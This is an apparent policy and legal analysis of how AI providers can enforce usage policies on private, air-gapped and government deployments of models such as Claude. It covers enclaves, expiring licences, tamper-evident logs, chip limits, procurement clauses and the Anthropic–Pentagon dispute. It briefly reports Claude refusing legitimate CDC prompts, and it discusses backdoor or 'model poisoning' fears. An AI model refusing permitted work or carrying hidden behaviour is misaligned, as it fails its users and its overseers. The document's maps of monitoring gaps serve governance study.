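Until recently, a practical obstacle was that large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), while most enclaves existed only on ordinary processors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) still describes most confidential computing that way, but newer products support GPUs. In June, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that Google's environment for shared confidential work was generally available with Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and that confidential machines with a newer Nvidia chip were in preview. Google's customers can also have Intel, rather than Google, check the attestation before a key is released.

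Since 2 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude has been able to run inside a customer's data centre, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026). It runs in an AI Factory, a dedicated installation for which the customer supplies space and power. Only AWS staff may operate the installation, which connects to one of AWS's ordinary cloud regions. Amazon says that its operators cannot access the data during processing and that Anthropic has no access to customers' content. AWS can therefore presumably stop an installation, but neither company is supposed to see what the customer asks Claude to do.

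Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, an article on a German news site, found no description of the product working without an outside connection and no independent test of the promise to keep operators out. (An outside firm had verified that promise for AWS's hardware by 2025, but the AI Factories use a newer generation of hardware.) He concluded that a customer could not keep using the product if its suppliers were unwilling or no longer allowed to serve it. That dependence also lets the suppliers enforce a usage policy by cutting off customers who break it.

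Keeping control is harder at an air-gapped site, because the machine cannot fetch the key from an outside server. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes an appliance from the cloud company Cirrascale that holds Gemini's weights only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that the machine shuts down if somebody tampers with it and then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Customers who never allow a connection get a new version of Gemini by swapping the entire server.

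These are a seller's claims, and Driggers did not say how a permanently isolated appliance gets its model back after an ordinary power cut. If the appliance needs a key or a new server from outside, every power cut gives the suppliers a chance to refuse. Otherwise, they can't refuse anything until the customer wants an upgrade.

Confidential computing can also reduce what the provider sees. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a hosted product, run by Cohere, in which nobody, including Cohere, should be able to read prompts or answers while the model runs. The forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* supports this arrangement because a court could not compel a provider to hand over what it cannot read. The arrangement also helps protect the provider's model against theft, but it leaves the provider without an archive of prompts and answers to search for misuse.

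### Licences that expire

A provider can make a model stop automatically when its licence expires. The provider signs a small licence file that sets how long the model may run, and the machine checks the signature and date before it answers requests. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a licence with a computing budget as well as an end date. The machine enforces both limits without contacting anyone, and only the renewal has to come from outside. At an air-gapped site, someone could bring the renewal in on a drive, like any other update.

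If the provider decides to cut off a customer with a thirty-day licence, the customer can keep using the model until the licence expires. That takes 15 days on average if the decision is equally likely to come on any day of the licence. In the hypothetical enclave case above, the licence reduces the total delay from 510 days to about 345. A customer who refuses to cooperate can keep using the model for at most 30 days after the decision, whereas without an expiring licence there was no limit.

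In fifteen days, the agency that profiles 100,000 residents a day would still get through another 1.5 million. A computing budget would help. If each licence covered only 600,000 requests, profiling all three million residents would take five licences, and the provider could refuse any of the four renewals. This works only if the agency's legitimate work needs far fewer requests than the profiling does.

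Shorter licences stop misuse sooner but also cut off more customers by accident. The table is based on the assumption that one renewal in a hundred fails for an innocent reason, such as a late courier or a missing signature.

| Length of licence | Average use after the decision | Longest use | Renewals a year | Chance of an accidental stop within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 52 | 41% |
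| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 12 | 11% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 4 | 4% |

A ten-day grace period would keep the hospital's model running when the courier is late, but it would also give the agency ten more days, because an isolated machine can't distinguish a lost renewal from a refused one. With a thirty-day licence, the agency could then keep using the model for an average of 25 days after the provider decides to stop renewing, and a maximum of 40.

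A military customer has particular reasons to refuse a thirty-day licence. Renewal is most likely to fail when a base is cut off, which may be when its staff need the model most. The supplier could also use each monthly renewal to apply pressure in a dispute, and the Pentagon already feared that kind of remote control. Because replacing a model is slow, a thirty-day licence would have expired long before the Pentagon was ready to do without Claude. A 180-day licence would give the customer more time, but misuse could then continue for up to half a year after the provider decides not to renew.

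Customers who reject these terms can instead choose a model they will own, with no licence to renew. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reports that Palantir now offers American agencies Nvidia's open models on isolated systems, and that the agencies own the customised models, including the weights.

One possible compromise is to take sole control of the signing key away from the provider. *Resourced Authority* proposes giving the key to a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives who must sign together. For example, if renewal required signatures from two of the provider, the ministry and an independent body, neither the provider nor the ministry could decide alone whether the model kept running. The independent body would in effect settle every dispute between them, so both would have to accept it before signing the contract.

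### Logs for a later auditor

An expiring licence lets the provider cut off a customer sooner, but it does not help anyone notice misuse. To make misuse detectable, the machine could keep a record of how the model is used, which an auditor accepted by both sides would open later. The customer's own staff run the machine, so the auditor needs some assurance that nobody has edited the record.

In a tamper-evident log, every entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so if somebody alters or deletes an entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small software library that works this way. In 2,000 random trials with four kinds of tampering, the library detected every change. Recording an event took tens of microseconds, far less than a model needs to write a sentence.

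The chain protects a log only once it has been sealed, so an outsider should hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. With the usual methods, the fingerprint is 64 characters long and reveals nothing about the entries. Even an air-gapped site could send one out on paper each month.

A log with an unbroken chain can still be missing requests, so the logging has to run inside the attested program and record every request. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such a system for an agency that uses AI to score grant applications. An auditor could confirm that the approved model and instructions were loaded, that the application was the one submitted, and that nobody changed the result afterwards. *IMMACULATE* (2026) addresses part of the problem with mathematics instead of protected hardware. Its auditor sends requests like any other user, then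 identifies itself and demands proof of which model produced the answers.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that tamper-evident logs predate current AI systems and that a public system for checking website certificates relies on them. The paper's prototype records the decisions of AI safeguards but has no outside witnesses yet. The unsolved problems are mostly institutional. An intelligence agency would have to give an auditor access, and the auditor would need permission to tell the provider at least whether the agency had broken the policy.

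If it did, the gain could be large. With an inspection every 90 days, the next one would come an average of 45 days after a long-running programme of misuse began. Adding 30 days for the provider to decide and 15 for the licence to run out brings the total to 90 days, compared with 510 before. This assumes that the auditor recognises the misuse at the first visit. An auditor has a better chance of doing so than a classifier, because the auditor can read thousands of near-identical requests together and ask the agency what they were for.

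### Reports without content

If the customer will not let anyone read its prompts, a classifier inside the enclave could sort them into categories, and the provider would receive only the totals, such as the number of translations, coding requests and attempts to identify a person. OpenAI's planned safety system would apply a similar idea to hosted models by reporting a problem's category and severity to the company.

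Using hardware to report on private deployments is still a proposal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that hardware could produce trustworthy measurements of AI work, such as its size or hours of operation, without exposing the work itself. Reporting categories of use would also require someone to define the categories and build a classifier that applies them correctly. Attestation can prove that the agreed classifier produced the totals, but not that it sorted the requests correctly.

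Such a report can also reveal too much. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) describes log entries that are all the same size, because even an entry's length can reveal information. A long entry, for example, may indicate a medical image. For an army, even totals may be secret, since a sudden rise in Persian translation could show an adversary where the army's analysts are focusing. The customer could delay the reports or round the numbers, but either change would make the reports less useful for detecting misuse.

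### Limits built into chips

Each measure so far protects one provider's model. A limit in the chip would apply to any model the machine runs, including downloaded weights that no provider controls.

Researchers designed these limits for other purposes, chiefly to stop unregulated training of dangerous models and to enforce export controls. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes chips that stop working unless they have an unused licence from a regulator. The report estimated that existing chips with certain common security features could support this within a year through an update to their firmware, the basic software built into them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that count their calculations and shut down or slow sharply when a budget runs out. The chips could request more over a network or, when offline, through people.

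These are still proposals, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that full governance features of this kind are not yet available for most hardware. They are also poorly suited to enforcing a usage policy, because a chip can count calculations but cannot detect whether they produce a weather forecast or a list of dissidents. A regulator would issue the licence, and it may have no interest in enforcing a private company's rules. Withholding the licence would also stop everything else running on those chips.

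| Measure | What it establishes | Whom the parties must trust | Works without a network | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights, key released after attestation | Approved software is running on genuine hardware | Chip maker, key server's operator, program's authors | Only if the key or the loaded model comes with the machine | Product |
| Expiring licence for a model | The signer allowed the model to run until a certain date | Whoever signs the licence | Yes, if someone carries in the renewals | Proposal |
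| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed the sealed record | Auditor, and the makers of the logging program | Yes, if the auditor visits | Prototypes |
| Report by category | The agreed classifier produced these totals | Classifier's makers | Yes, if someone carries out the reports | Preview for hosted models, proposal for private ones |
| Limit in the chip | The chip has not exceeded its budget | Chip maker and regulator | Yes, between renewals | Proposal |

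### Approved software, unknown purpose

Two offices of the same ministry could each run Claude in an enclave, one to plan deliveries to hospitals and the other to rank residents by political loyalty. Both would pass attestation and get the key because they use the approved software on genuine chips. Attestation identifies the software on a machine but not who is using it or why.

Tying a safety classifier to the weights helps with requests that look harmful, since neither office could remove it, but not with the clerical-looking requests that make up most of a profiling project. *Resourced Authority* describes determining whether harm occurred as "the part hardware cannot produce". Somebody outside the machine has to make that judgment and report it to whoever signs the next licence.

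### Cloud companies as a third party

Most of these schemes need a third party to hold a key, check a log or receive a report. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024), which examined how governments could regulate the most advanced AI, proposed a broader role for the companies that rent out computing power. These companies would secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. Much of this would not require reading anyone's data. A cloud company can check a customer's identity, work out what type of job is running, such as training a model or using one, and add up the computing power it uses.

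An AI Factory gives AWS some of these abilities inside the customer's own building. AWS employees run the equipment, the customer's accounts are with AWS, and the installation depends on a region that AWS controls. But the checks on identity, type of job and computing power were designed for large training runs. Checking identity and type of job would not distinguish a ministry that uses Claude to profile residents from one that uses it to translate medical leaflets, because both are known customers running the same type of job.

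Cloud companies also have commercial reasons not to enforce a provider's policy. The customer they would police pays them, and under the reported Nimbus terms Google and Amazon gave up any right to suspend Israel's service. Amazon also sells models that compete with Anthropic's, including Ergo, an open model it released in the same week as the on-premises version of Claude. A cloud company that enforces another company's usage policy risks losing a valuable contract, so it will probably be reluctant to do so unless a law or its agreement with the provider requires it. Heim and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and discussed how to regulate the cloud companies themselves. Their scheme has a further difficulty when the customer is a government, because the cloud company would be reporting the government to itself unless its reports went to a court or another independent body.

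Splitting the work among several parties would make everyone less dependent on a single company's goodwill. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that attestation is most effective alongside institutional safeguards, such as reporting on the use of computing power. One company could run the machines, a second could verify the attestation, as Intel already can for some Google customers, and an auditor could hold the key to the log. No single party could then both read the customer's prompts and switch off its model. In a classified enclave, however, each party would need security clearances from the government whose conduct it was supposed to check.

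## What a contract can secure

A provider can still rely on its contract when it cannot withhold a key, read logs or get a cloud company to act for it. The contract can forbid a use, require the customer to answer questions and let the provider suspend the service. These rights are much weaker if the final user never signed the contract, or if another document takes precedence over the usage policy.

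### How a policy becomes binding

A usage policy on a company's website binds customers only after they agree to a contract that makes the policy one of its terms, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow customers and their users to use Claude only in compliance with the Usage Policy. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement also incorporates OpenAI's policies.

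Providers revise their policies, so the contract also has to settle which version applies. An OpenAI customer who has signed an order generally stays under the policies in force at signing until the order renews or the customer starts using a new service. If OpenAI banned another kind of surveillance in March, a ministry that signed in January could continue it for the rest of the order's term.

OpenAI's agreement sets an order of precedence for conflicts between the contract documents. The order form comes first, then the terms for particular services, then the agreement itself, and the policies last. If an order form allows "all lawful purposes" and the usage policy forbids something lawful, the order form prevails. When a customer buys through a reseller, the customer and the reseller sign the order form. On a literal reading, a reseller could therefore agree to a term that overrides OpenAI's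 usage policy, although OpenAI's contract with the reseller may well forbid that.

Neither company's standard terms let it inspect a customer's systems. OpenAI's agreement provides only for audits of OpenAI's own security, and the customer may ask for the reports. Anthropic requires customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their use of the service. This duty could matter most where Anthropic cannot see any prompts. If an agency ignored a letter asking whether it had profiled residents, Anthropic could easily prove that breach, even if it could never prove the profiling.

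A contract can also give the provider a little information about use on somebody else's machines. Under its terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) received data on how much each customer used the model, partly to monitor compliance with its usage policy. It did not receive any content. A sudden jump in use could give it a reason to ask questions.

### Suspension, termination and damages

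Suspension is the most useful remedy because it is quick and does not require a court. Anthropic's standard terms allow it as soon as the company reasonably believes that a customer or one of the customer's users is breaking the policy, and exclude liability for the consequences. OpenAI can suspend a customer who breaks its policies or whose use creates a credible risk of harm.

Termination for breach is slower. Both companies must give notice of a serious breach and allow thirty days to fix it. The agency in the earlier example needs thirty days to profile three million residents, so it could finish within the notice period and truthfully report that it had stopped. Anthropic can also end its standard contract on thirty days' notice without alleging a breach, but OpenAI has no such right under its agreement.

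Damages are a weak remedy for this kind of breach. A provider that sues has to show what it lost, and an agency that profiles residents but pays its bills causes the provider little loss beyond damage to its reputation. Anthropic's terms exclude claims for lost goodwill and cap most other claims at the previous twelve months' fees. OpenAI's terms are stronger because they allow claims for indirect losses when a customer breaks the use restrictions and lift the cap for wilful misconduct. The residents suffer most of the harm, but OpenAI's agreement gives third parties no right to sue under it.

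Anthropic's 2025 *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government agencies that buy through Carahsoft, a large software reseller, differ from its standard terms in several ways. The table compares this version with the two standard contracts.

| Term | Anthropic, standard | Anthropic, US agencies through Carahsoft | OpenAI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version of the usage policy | Anthropic can change its terms 30 days after posting the change | Generally waits for the next order or an additional purchase | Generally waits for the next order or renewal |
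| Duty to answer questions about use | Yes | Yes | None |
| Suspension for breaking the policy | On reasonable belief | On a breach, as far as the law permits | On a breach, or a credible risk of harm |
| Provider's right to leave without a breach by the customer | 30 days' notice | Only if the reseller fails to pay | None |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees that the reseller paid | 12 months' fees, with no cap for wilful misconduct |
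| First formal step in a dispute | Talks, then arbitration | A claim under the Contract Disputes Act | Talks, then arbitration |

### Losing a term along the chain

Suppose a contractor builds Claude into an intelligence platform and sells the platform to an agency, whose officers use it. Anthropic's contract is with the contractor. Anthropic's standard terms treat the officers as the contractor's "users" and require them to follow the usage policy, but neither the officers nor their agency has agreed to those terms. The contractor therefore has to include the policy in its own contract with the agency, and the agency has to tell its officers about it.

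| Link | What carries the policy | How it can get lost | Whom the provider can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider to contractor | The provider's terms | A negotiated order outranks the policy | The contractor |
| Contractor to agency | A clause in the contractor's sale | The contractor leaves it out, or a procurement rule overrides it | The contractor; normally not the agency |
| Agency to officer | Internal orders and training | Nobody tells the officer, or another agency borrows the platform | The contractor, if its contract covers the officer's conduct |

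In general, only the parties to a contract can sue for breach of it. An agency that violates the usage policy therefore breaches a contract only if the contractor wrote the policy into its agreement with the agency. Even then, the contractor may not want to sue its own customer. Anthropic could suspend the contractor, but the contractor would then fail to deliver what it owes the agency. When a supplier's policy conflicts with a paying agency's orders, a contractor will probably side with the agency unless the supplier is hard to replace.

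A provider can secure some enforcement rights by contracting directly with the final user, even when another company runs the model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Claude as sold by Anthropic, so customers accept Anthropic's terms, including its usage policy and its right to suspend them. Anthropic can therefore demand answers from a customer without AWS's help, but it needs AWS to carry out a suspension. By contrast, AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models on the same platform, and adds the developer's licence to its own terms.

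Buying through Carahsoft also creates a direct agreement, with signature lines for both Anthropic and the agency. That agreement may not be enough for Anthropic to bring a claim. Avue Technologies, another software company that had sold through Carahsoft, accused the Food and Drug Administration of breaking its licence terms. In 2024 a federal appeals court let the case continue because Avue had a serious enough argument that it was a party to a government contract, but did not decide whether it was one.

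### Enforcing a contract against a government

American agencies usually buy commercial software on the seller's standard licence, to the extent that it complies with federal law and meets the government's needs. Both conditions weaken a usage policy. For instance, the Anti-Deficiency Act bars agencies from promising money that Congress has not provided. The Carahsoft terms therefore omit the customer's usual promise to cover Anthropic's costs if someone sues Anthropic over a forbidden use.

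The rules on disputes are a bigger obstacle to enforcement. Anthropic's terms for government agencies allow suspension for a breach "as permitted by applicable law". They also require Anthropic to keep performing until any contract dispute is finally resolved, and to comply with decisions of the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. An agency that denied breaking the policy could argue that Anthropic must keep Claude running while they litigate. Anthropic could reply that the specific right to suspend would mean nothing if an agency could defeat it just by denying the breach. The wording supports both arguments, and a cautious company would hesitate to act on its own reading.

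The duty to keep performing, if it applies, greatly lengthens the delays set out earlier. A claim against the agency goes first to the contracting officer, who has sixty days to decide a small claim and can take longer over a large one. A contractor that loses can appeal to a board within ninety days or go to court within a year. The agency's own official therefore makes the first decision on whether the agency broke the policy, and the agency can continue the disputed use in the meantime. Even if the provider wins, the courts that hear contract claims against the United States mostly award money and generally cannot order an agency to stop the disputed use.

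Secrecy can prevent a provider from proving that an agency breached its usage policy in a classified enclave, because the provider would need prompts, logs or witnesses that the government controls. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, state secrets prevented the courts from deciding whether the government had caused the contractors' delays. The Supreme Court left both sides where they had been on the day they sued. If a court did the same in a dispute over a usage policy, the agency could keep using the model inside the enclave.

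### Procurement rules that displace the policy

A government can also use its position as a buyer to keep a usage policy out of the contract. In a memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any department contract for AI services. The order applies to officials, so the language binds a supplier only once the supplier signs a contract that includes it. OpenAI and Google both accepted versions of the language, as described above.

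Another of Hegseth's instructions makes it harder for a provider to use updates as leverage. He wanted the department to have the newest models within thirty days of their public release, and told officials to make this a primary criterion in choosing suppliers. A provider that withheld a new version to enforce its policy would do badly on that criterion when it next bid for work.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for agencies across the federal government, went further in its first draft of a standard AI clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which it issued for comment in March, would have weakened all three powers on which enforcement depends:

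- The provider's staff could look at government data only as far as strictly necessary to supply the system or respond to incidents, and the government would see a log of each access. Checking for breaches of a usage policy was not among the permitted reasons.
- The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". The draft did not require anyone to retrain a model, so trained refusals could apparently have stayed, but a classifier that blocked requests under the usage policy would have broken the clause.
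- The government would get an irrevocable licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract.

The clause would also have overridden any conflicting terms from the contractor or the company behind the model. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned contractors in *AI for Government* (2026) that the clause would take precedence over commercial licences. In a letter to GSA, *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), an advocacy group expressed "grave concerns" about the licence and argued that "any lawful use" only sounds reasonable.

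The case for a standard clause is reasonable. An agency may use dozens of products, each with its own policy that the supplier can rewrite, and its staff can't easily keep track of them. Taxpayers may also lose out if a supplier can disable a system the agency depends on. But an agency could solve the first problem without removing the policy, by keeping the version in force when it orders, as the Carahsoft terms do.

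GSA published a much narrower draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract. An agency that bought a model to draft letters about benefits could no longer rely on the clause if it used the model to rank residents by loyalty. But the agency would still write the scope and could make it as broad as it liked. The law firm also found the draft meaningfully fairer to contractors. If a model failed the government's rules on political neutrality, the contractor would get written notice and a chance to fix it before having to pay for its removal. The firm's summary of the changes does not mention the ban on refusals.

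The June draft divided suppliers into those that develop a model, run it, adapt it, or deliver the finished service to the government, and would have required contractors to pass a separate set of obligations to each. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, pointed out that these obligations would reach companies that had no contract with the government. This is also flow-down, but it runs from the customer towards the provider, and a usage policy has to go in the opposite direction. The government can make its terms a condition of buying, while the provider usually depends on the contractor to insist on the usage policy.

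In August the contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but called the flow-down clause unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A company that publishes weights for anyone to download often has no contract with the people who use them, so it has nowhere to put the clause.

By 1 October GSA had issued the clause as a "deviation", a change to its buying rules that it can apply before completing a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that agencies could use it immediately, while *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) said it would take effect on 19 October. Both reported that GSA had accepted some of the changes commenters wanted. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that some commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The June draft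 is a guide to the clause now in use, but contractors can't assume the final wording matches it.

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on buying AI on 20 October. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that officials can use to obtain documents from suppliers and to write "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into contracts. The report does not mention suppliers' usage policies. The guidance acknowledges that officials will generally learn more about a model from companies closer to its developer. Each extra company between the developer and the final user likewise makes it harder for the developer to learn what that user is doing.

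### What "any lawful use" leaves to the customer

Much of a typical usage policy forbids things that are already crimes, such as fraud or producing sexual material about children. An "any lawful use" term does not permit these, but it prevents the provider from prohibiting lawful uses. In the United States, those may include analysing location data that an agency has bought and using some kinds of autonomous weapon.

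If a contract allows "any lawful use" with no other limits, the provider has to show that the agency's mass surveillance was illegal, whereas under an ordinary usage policy it only has to show that the surveillance took place. Showing illegality usually takes more facts and a harder legal argument.

In practice, the agency's own lawyers decide first whether a use is lawful, and their opinion may be secret. A court can overrule them, but only if someone who knows about the use can sue. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a provision of the Patriot Act, with approval from a court that sat in secret. The public learned of the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the provision had never authorised it. A supplier with an "any lawful use" contract would have had little basis to object during those nine years,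 even if it had known what the agency was doing.

What counts as "lawful" can also change after the parties sign. Unless the contract specifies the law as of a particular date, the natural reading is that a use must be lawful when it happens. If Congress later repealed a limit on surveillance, the customer could do more with the model without asking the provider, and if Congress added a limit, the customer could do less.

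Some limits are easier to change because the customer writes them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, so the department can amend it without Congress. A supplier can protect itself by naming a specific version in the contract, as OpenAI's agreement does with the directive of January 2023. The supplier loses nothing if the rules later become stricter, because the customer must obey the new rules anyway. But a dated reference preserves only what the old text required, and it works only if the contract clearly obliges the customer to keep following that text. If the contract mentions the directive only as a description of current law, the department could argue that a later version replaces it.

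The lawyers quoted earlier differ on how much careful wording can achieve. Bullock and Carson saw OpenAI's March clauses as an improvement, while Tillipman worried more about which provision would control in a conflict. These views are compatible. Precise wording helps a department that wants to comply and gives a supplier a better argument against one that doesn't, but it can't give the supplier evidence of a violation or the power to stop the use during the dispute.

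Google's agreement says that its technology "should not" serve certain purposes, which is weaker than "must not" or "may not". The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for American government purchasing, has long defined "should" as an expected course of action that officials follow unless it is inappropriate in the circumstances. That definition doesn't automatically govern Google's contract, but a procurement official is likely to read the word the same way. The department could decide that a particular operation justified an exception, and Google would have difficulty arguing that this was a breach.

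The agreement also describes the technology as "not intended for" those purposes, which expresses Google's intention but places no duty on the department. The phrase may still help Google if somebody harmed by such a use sued the company, because it could point out that it had warned the military against it.

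## The dispute over an "operational veto"

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March 2026, its officials argued that the company's usage policy amounted to a veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that it could neither see nor stop what the military did with Claude. The dispute produced sworn evidence about how much control a provider keeps over a model on a classified network. Two federal courts drew opposite conclusions from much of the same history.

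### From supplier to supply-chain risk

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts, and in it Judge Rita Lin noted which ones were undisputed. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. The Pentagon accessed Claude Gov through other companies' platforms, and those companies agreed to a looser usage policy than ordinary customers did. By January 2026 that policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit describes lethal autonomous warfare as a situation in which a model could identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the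 strike by itself.

These two limits caused no trouble for a long time. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support Top Secret work. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The conflict began that autumn, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language.

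Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that if used for surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. In its later complaint, which the forum post *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation* reproduces, Anthropic added that it had never tested Claude for either use. Amodei offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

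The dispute worsened when, during a military operation, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor that supports the department about the use of Claude. Press reports linked the question to the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Northern District of California, the record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities or the legality or morality of its use. Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Michael still listed the episode among his reasons for calling Anthropic a threat.

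A provider that can't read a customer's prompts can only find out whether the customer is following the policy by asking. Here the question counted against the company, which will probably make other Pentagon suppliers more hesitant to ask.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the "all lawful uses" term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

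Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then accused the company in a post of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also announced that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

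Michael signed a four-page risk memo afterwards, on Monday, 2 March, and Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts.

### How a usage policy could become a veto

Michael wrote in his memo that "Anthropic seeks to grant itself an operational veto", and that this met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. The department's case, put in order, has four steps:

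1. Anthropic forbids some military uses that the law allows.
2. Anthropic decides through training how Claude behaves, and outsiders cannot fully inspect the result.
3. Anthropic could therefore deny the military a function it needs, perhaps in the middle of an operation.
4. A product whose supplier could do this is a supply-chain risk, so the department may exclude it.

Nobody disputes the first step, but the word "veto" implies more than that. Michael based the word partly on a meeting on 4 December 2025. He declared that Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. If he remembered the meeting correctly, his alarm is understandable, since an officer can't wait for a company to return a call when a missile is on its way. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational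 decisions.

Even so, that kind of veto would have existed only in the contract. Claude would have worked whether or not anyone made the call. An officer who ignored the contract could have gone ahead without Anthropic knowing. The restriction would have bound the department only because the department meant to honour its contracts. The objection has some force, because a customer who keeps its promises loses an option by making one. But it is an objection to signing the term, which the department could avoid by buying from another supplier.

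The second step is also largely true. Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains the model on a written constitution. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said this leads Claude to balance helpfulness against harm and to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. This training can also interfere with legitimate work. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

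The third step depends on when Anthropic could act. Training a refusal into a model before delivery is very different from switching the model off while soldiers are using it, and Michael's memo covered both. He warned that Anthropic might "disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a battle if the company believed someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned of backdoors and of "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

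### What Anthropic could do after delivery

Anthropic answered with sworn declarations from Kaplan and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, describing how a new model reaches a military system. Anthropic hands the model to the department or its main contractor. Cloud companies and the department then test its security and try it on prompts that imitate real work, comparing its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic may respond to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. The department decides whether to approve the model.

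After that, by Anthropic's account, it has almost no power left.

| Power | What Anthropic can do once Claude is on a Pentagon system |
|---|---|
| Read the department's prompts | Nothing |
| Read safety alerts | Nothing; the software scores each prompt for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores |
| Block a request | Nothing; the scoring software cannot intervene |
| Change the model | Only offer a newly trained replacement, which the department tests and approves |
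| Switch the model off | Nothing |
| Enforce the usage policy | Rely on the contract |

MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* reports that Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit the same thing. The company also swore that the installed model is static and cannot degrade on its own, which answers the point about drift.

These witnesses work for Anthropic and had a strong reason to play down its control. But the government offered no evidence to contradict them, and its own argument relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing. Their sworn account is also more reliable than thezvi's report of a more active safety stack, at least for the version in use in early 2026. It makes OpenAI's remark that other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies seem fairer to Anthropic.

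To show that it was not a danger to the military, Anthropic had to prove that it could not enforce its own usage policy on the military.

### The government's change of position

Michael's account changed within a week. On 17 March he declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second declaration, filed on 24 March, dealt only with the risk in updated models. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They said the concern was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behaviour into a new version before delivering it.

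The government made other concessions too. At the March hearing it would not agree to an order blocking Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, but by the summer it had conceded that no statute authorised the ban. It also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. By the 30 July hearing, which Parloff covered live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the government's case rested only on distrust of the company and fear of undisclosed guardrails.

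The second account is more believable than the first because a provider shapes each version before delivering it. But every supplier does this, including those that replaced Anthropic. Anthropic differed only in what the department thought of its intentions.

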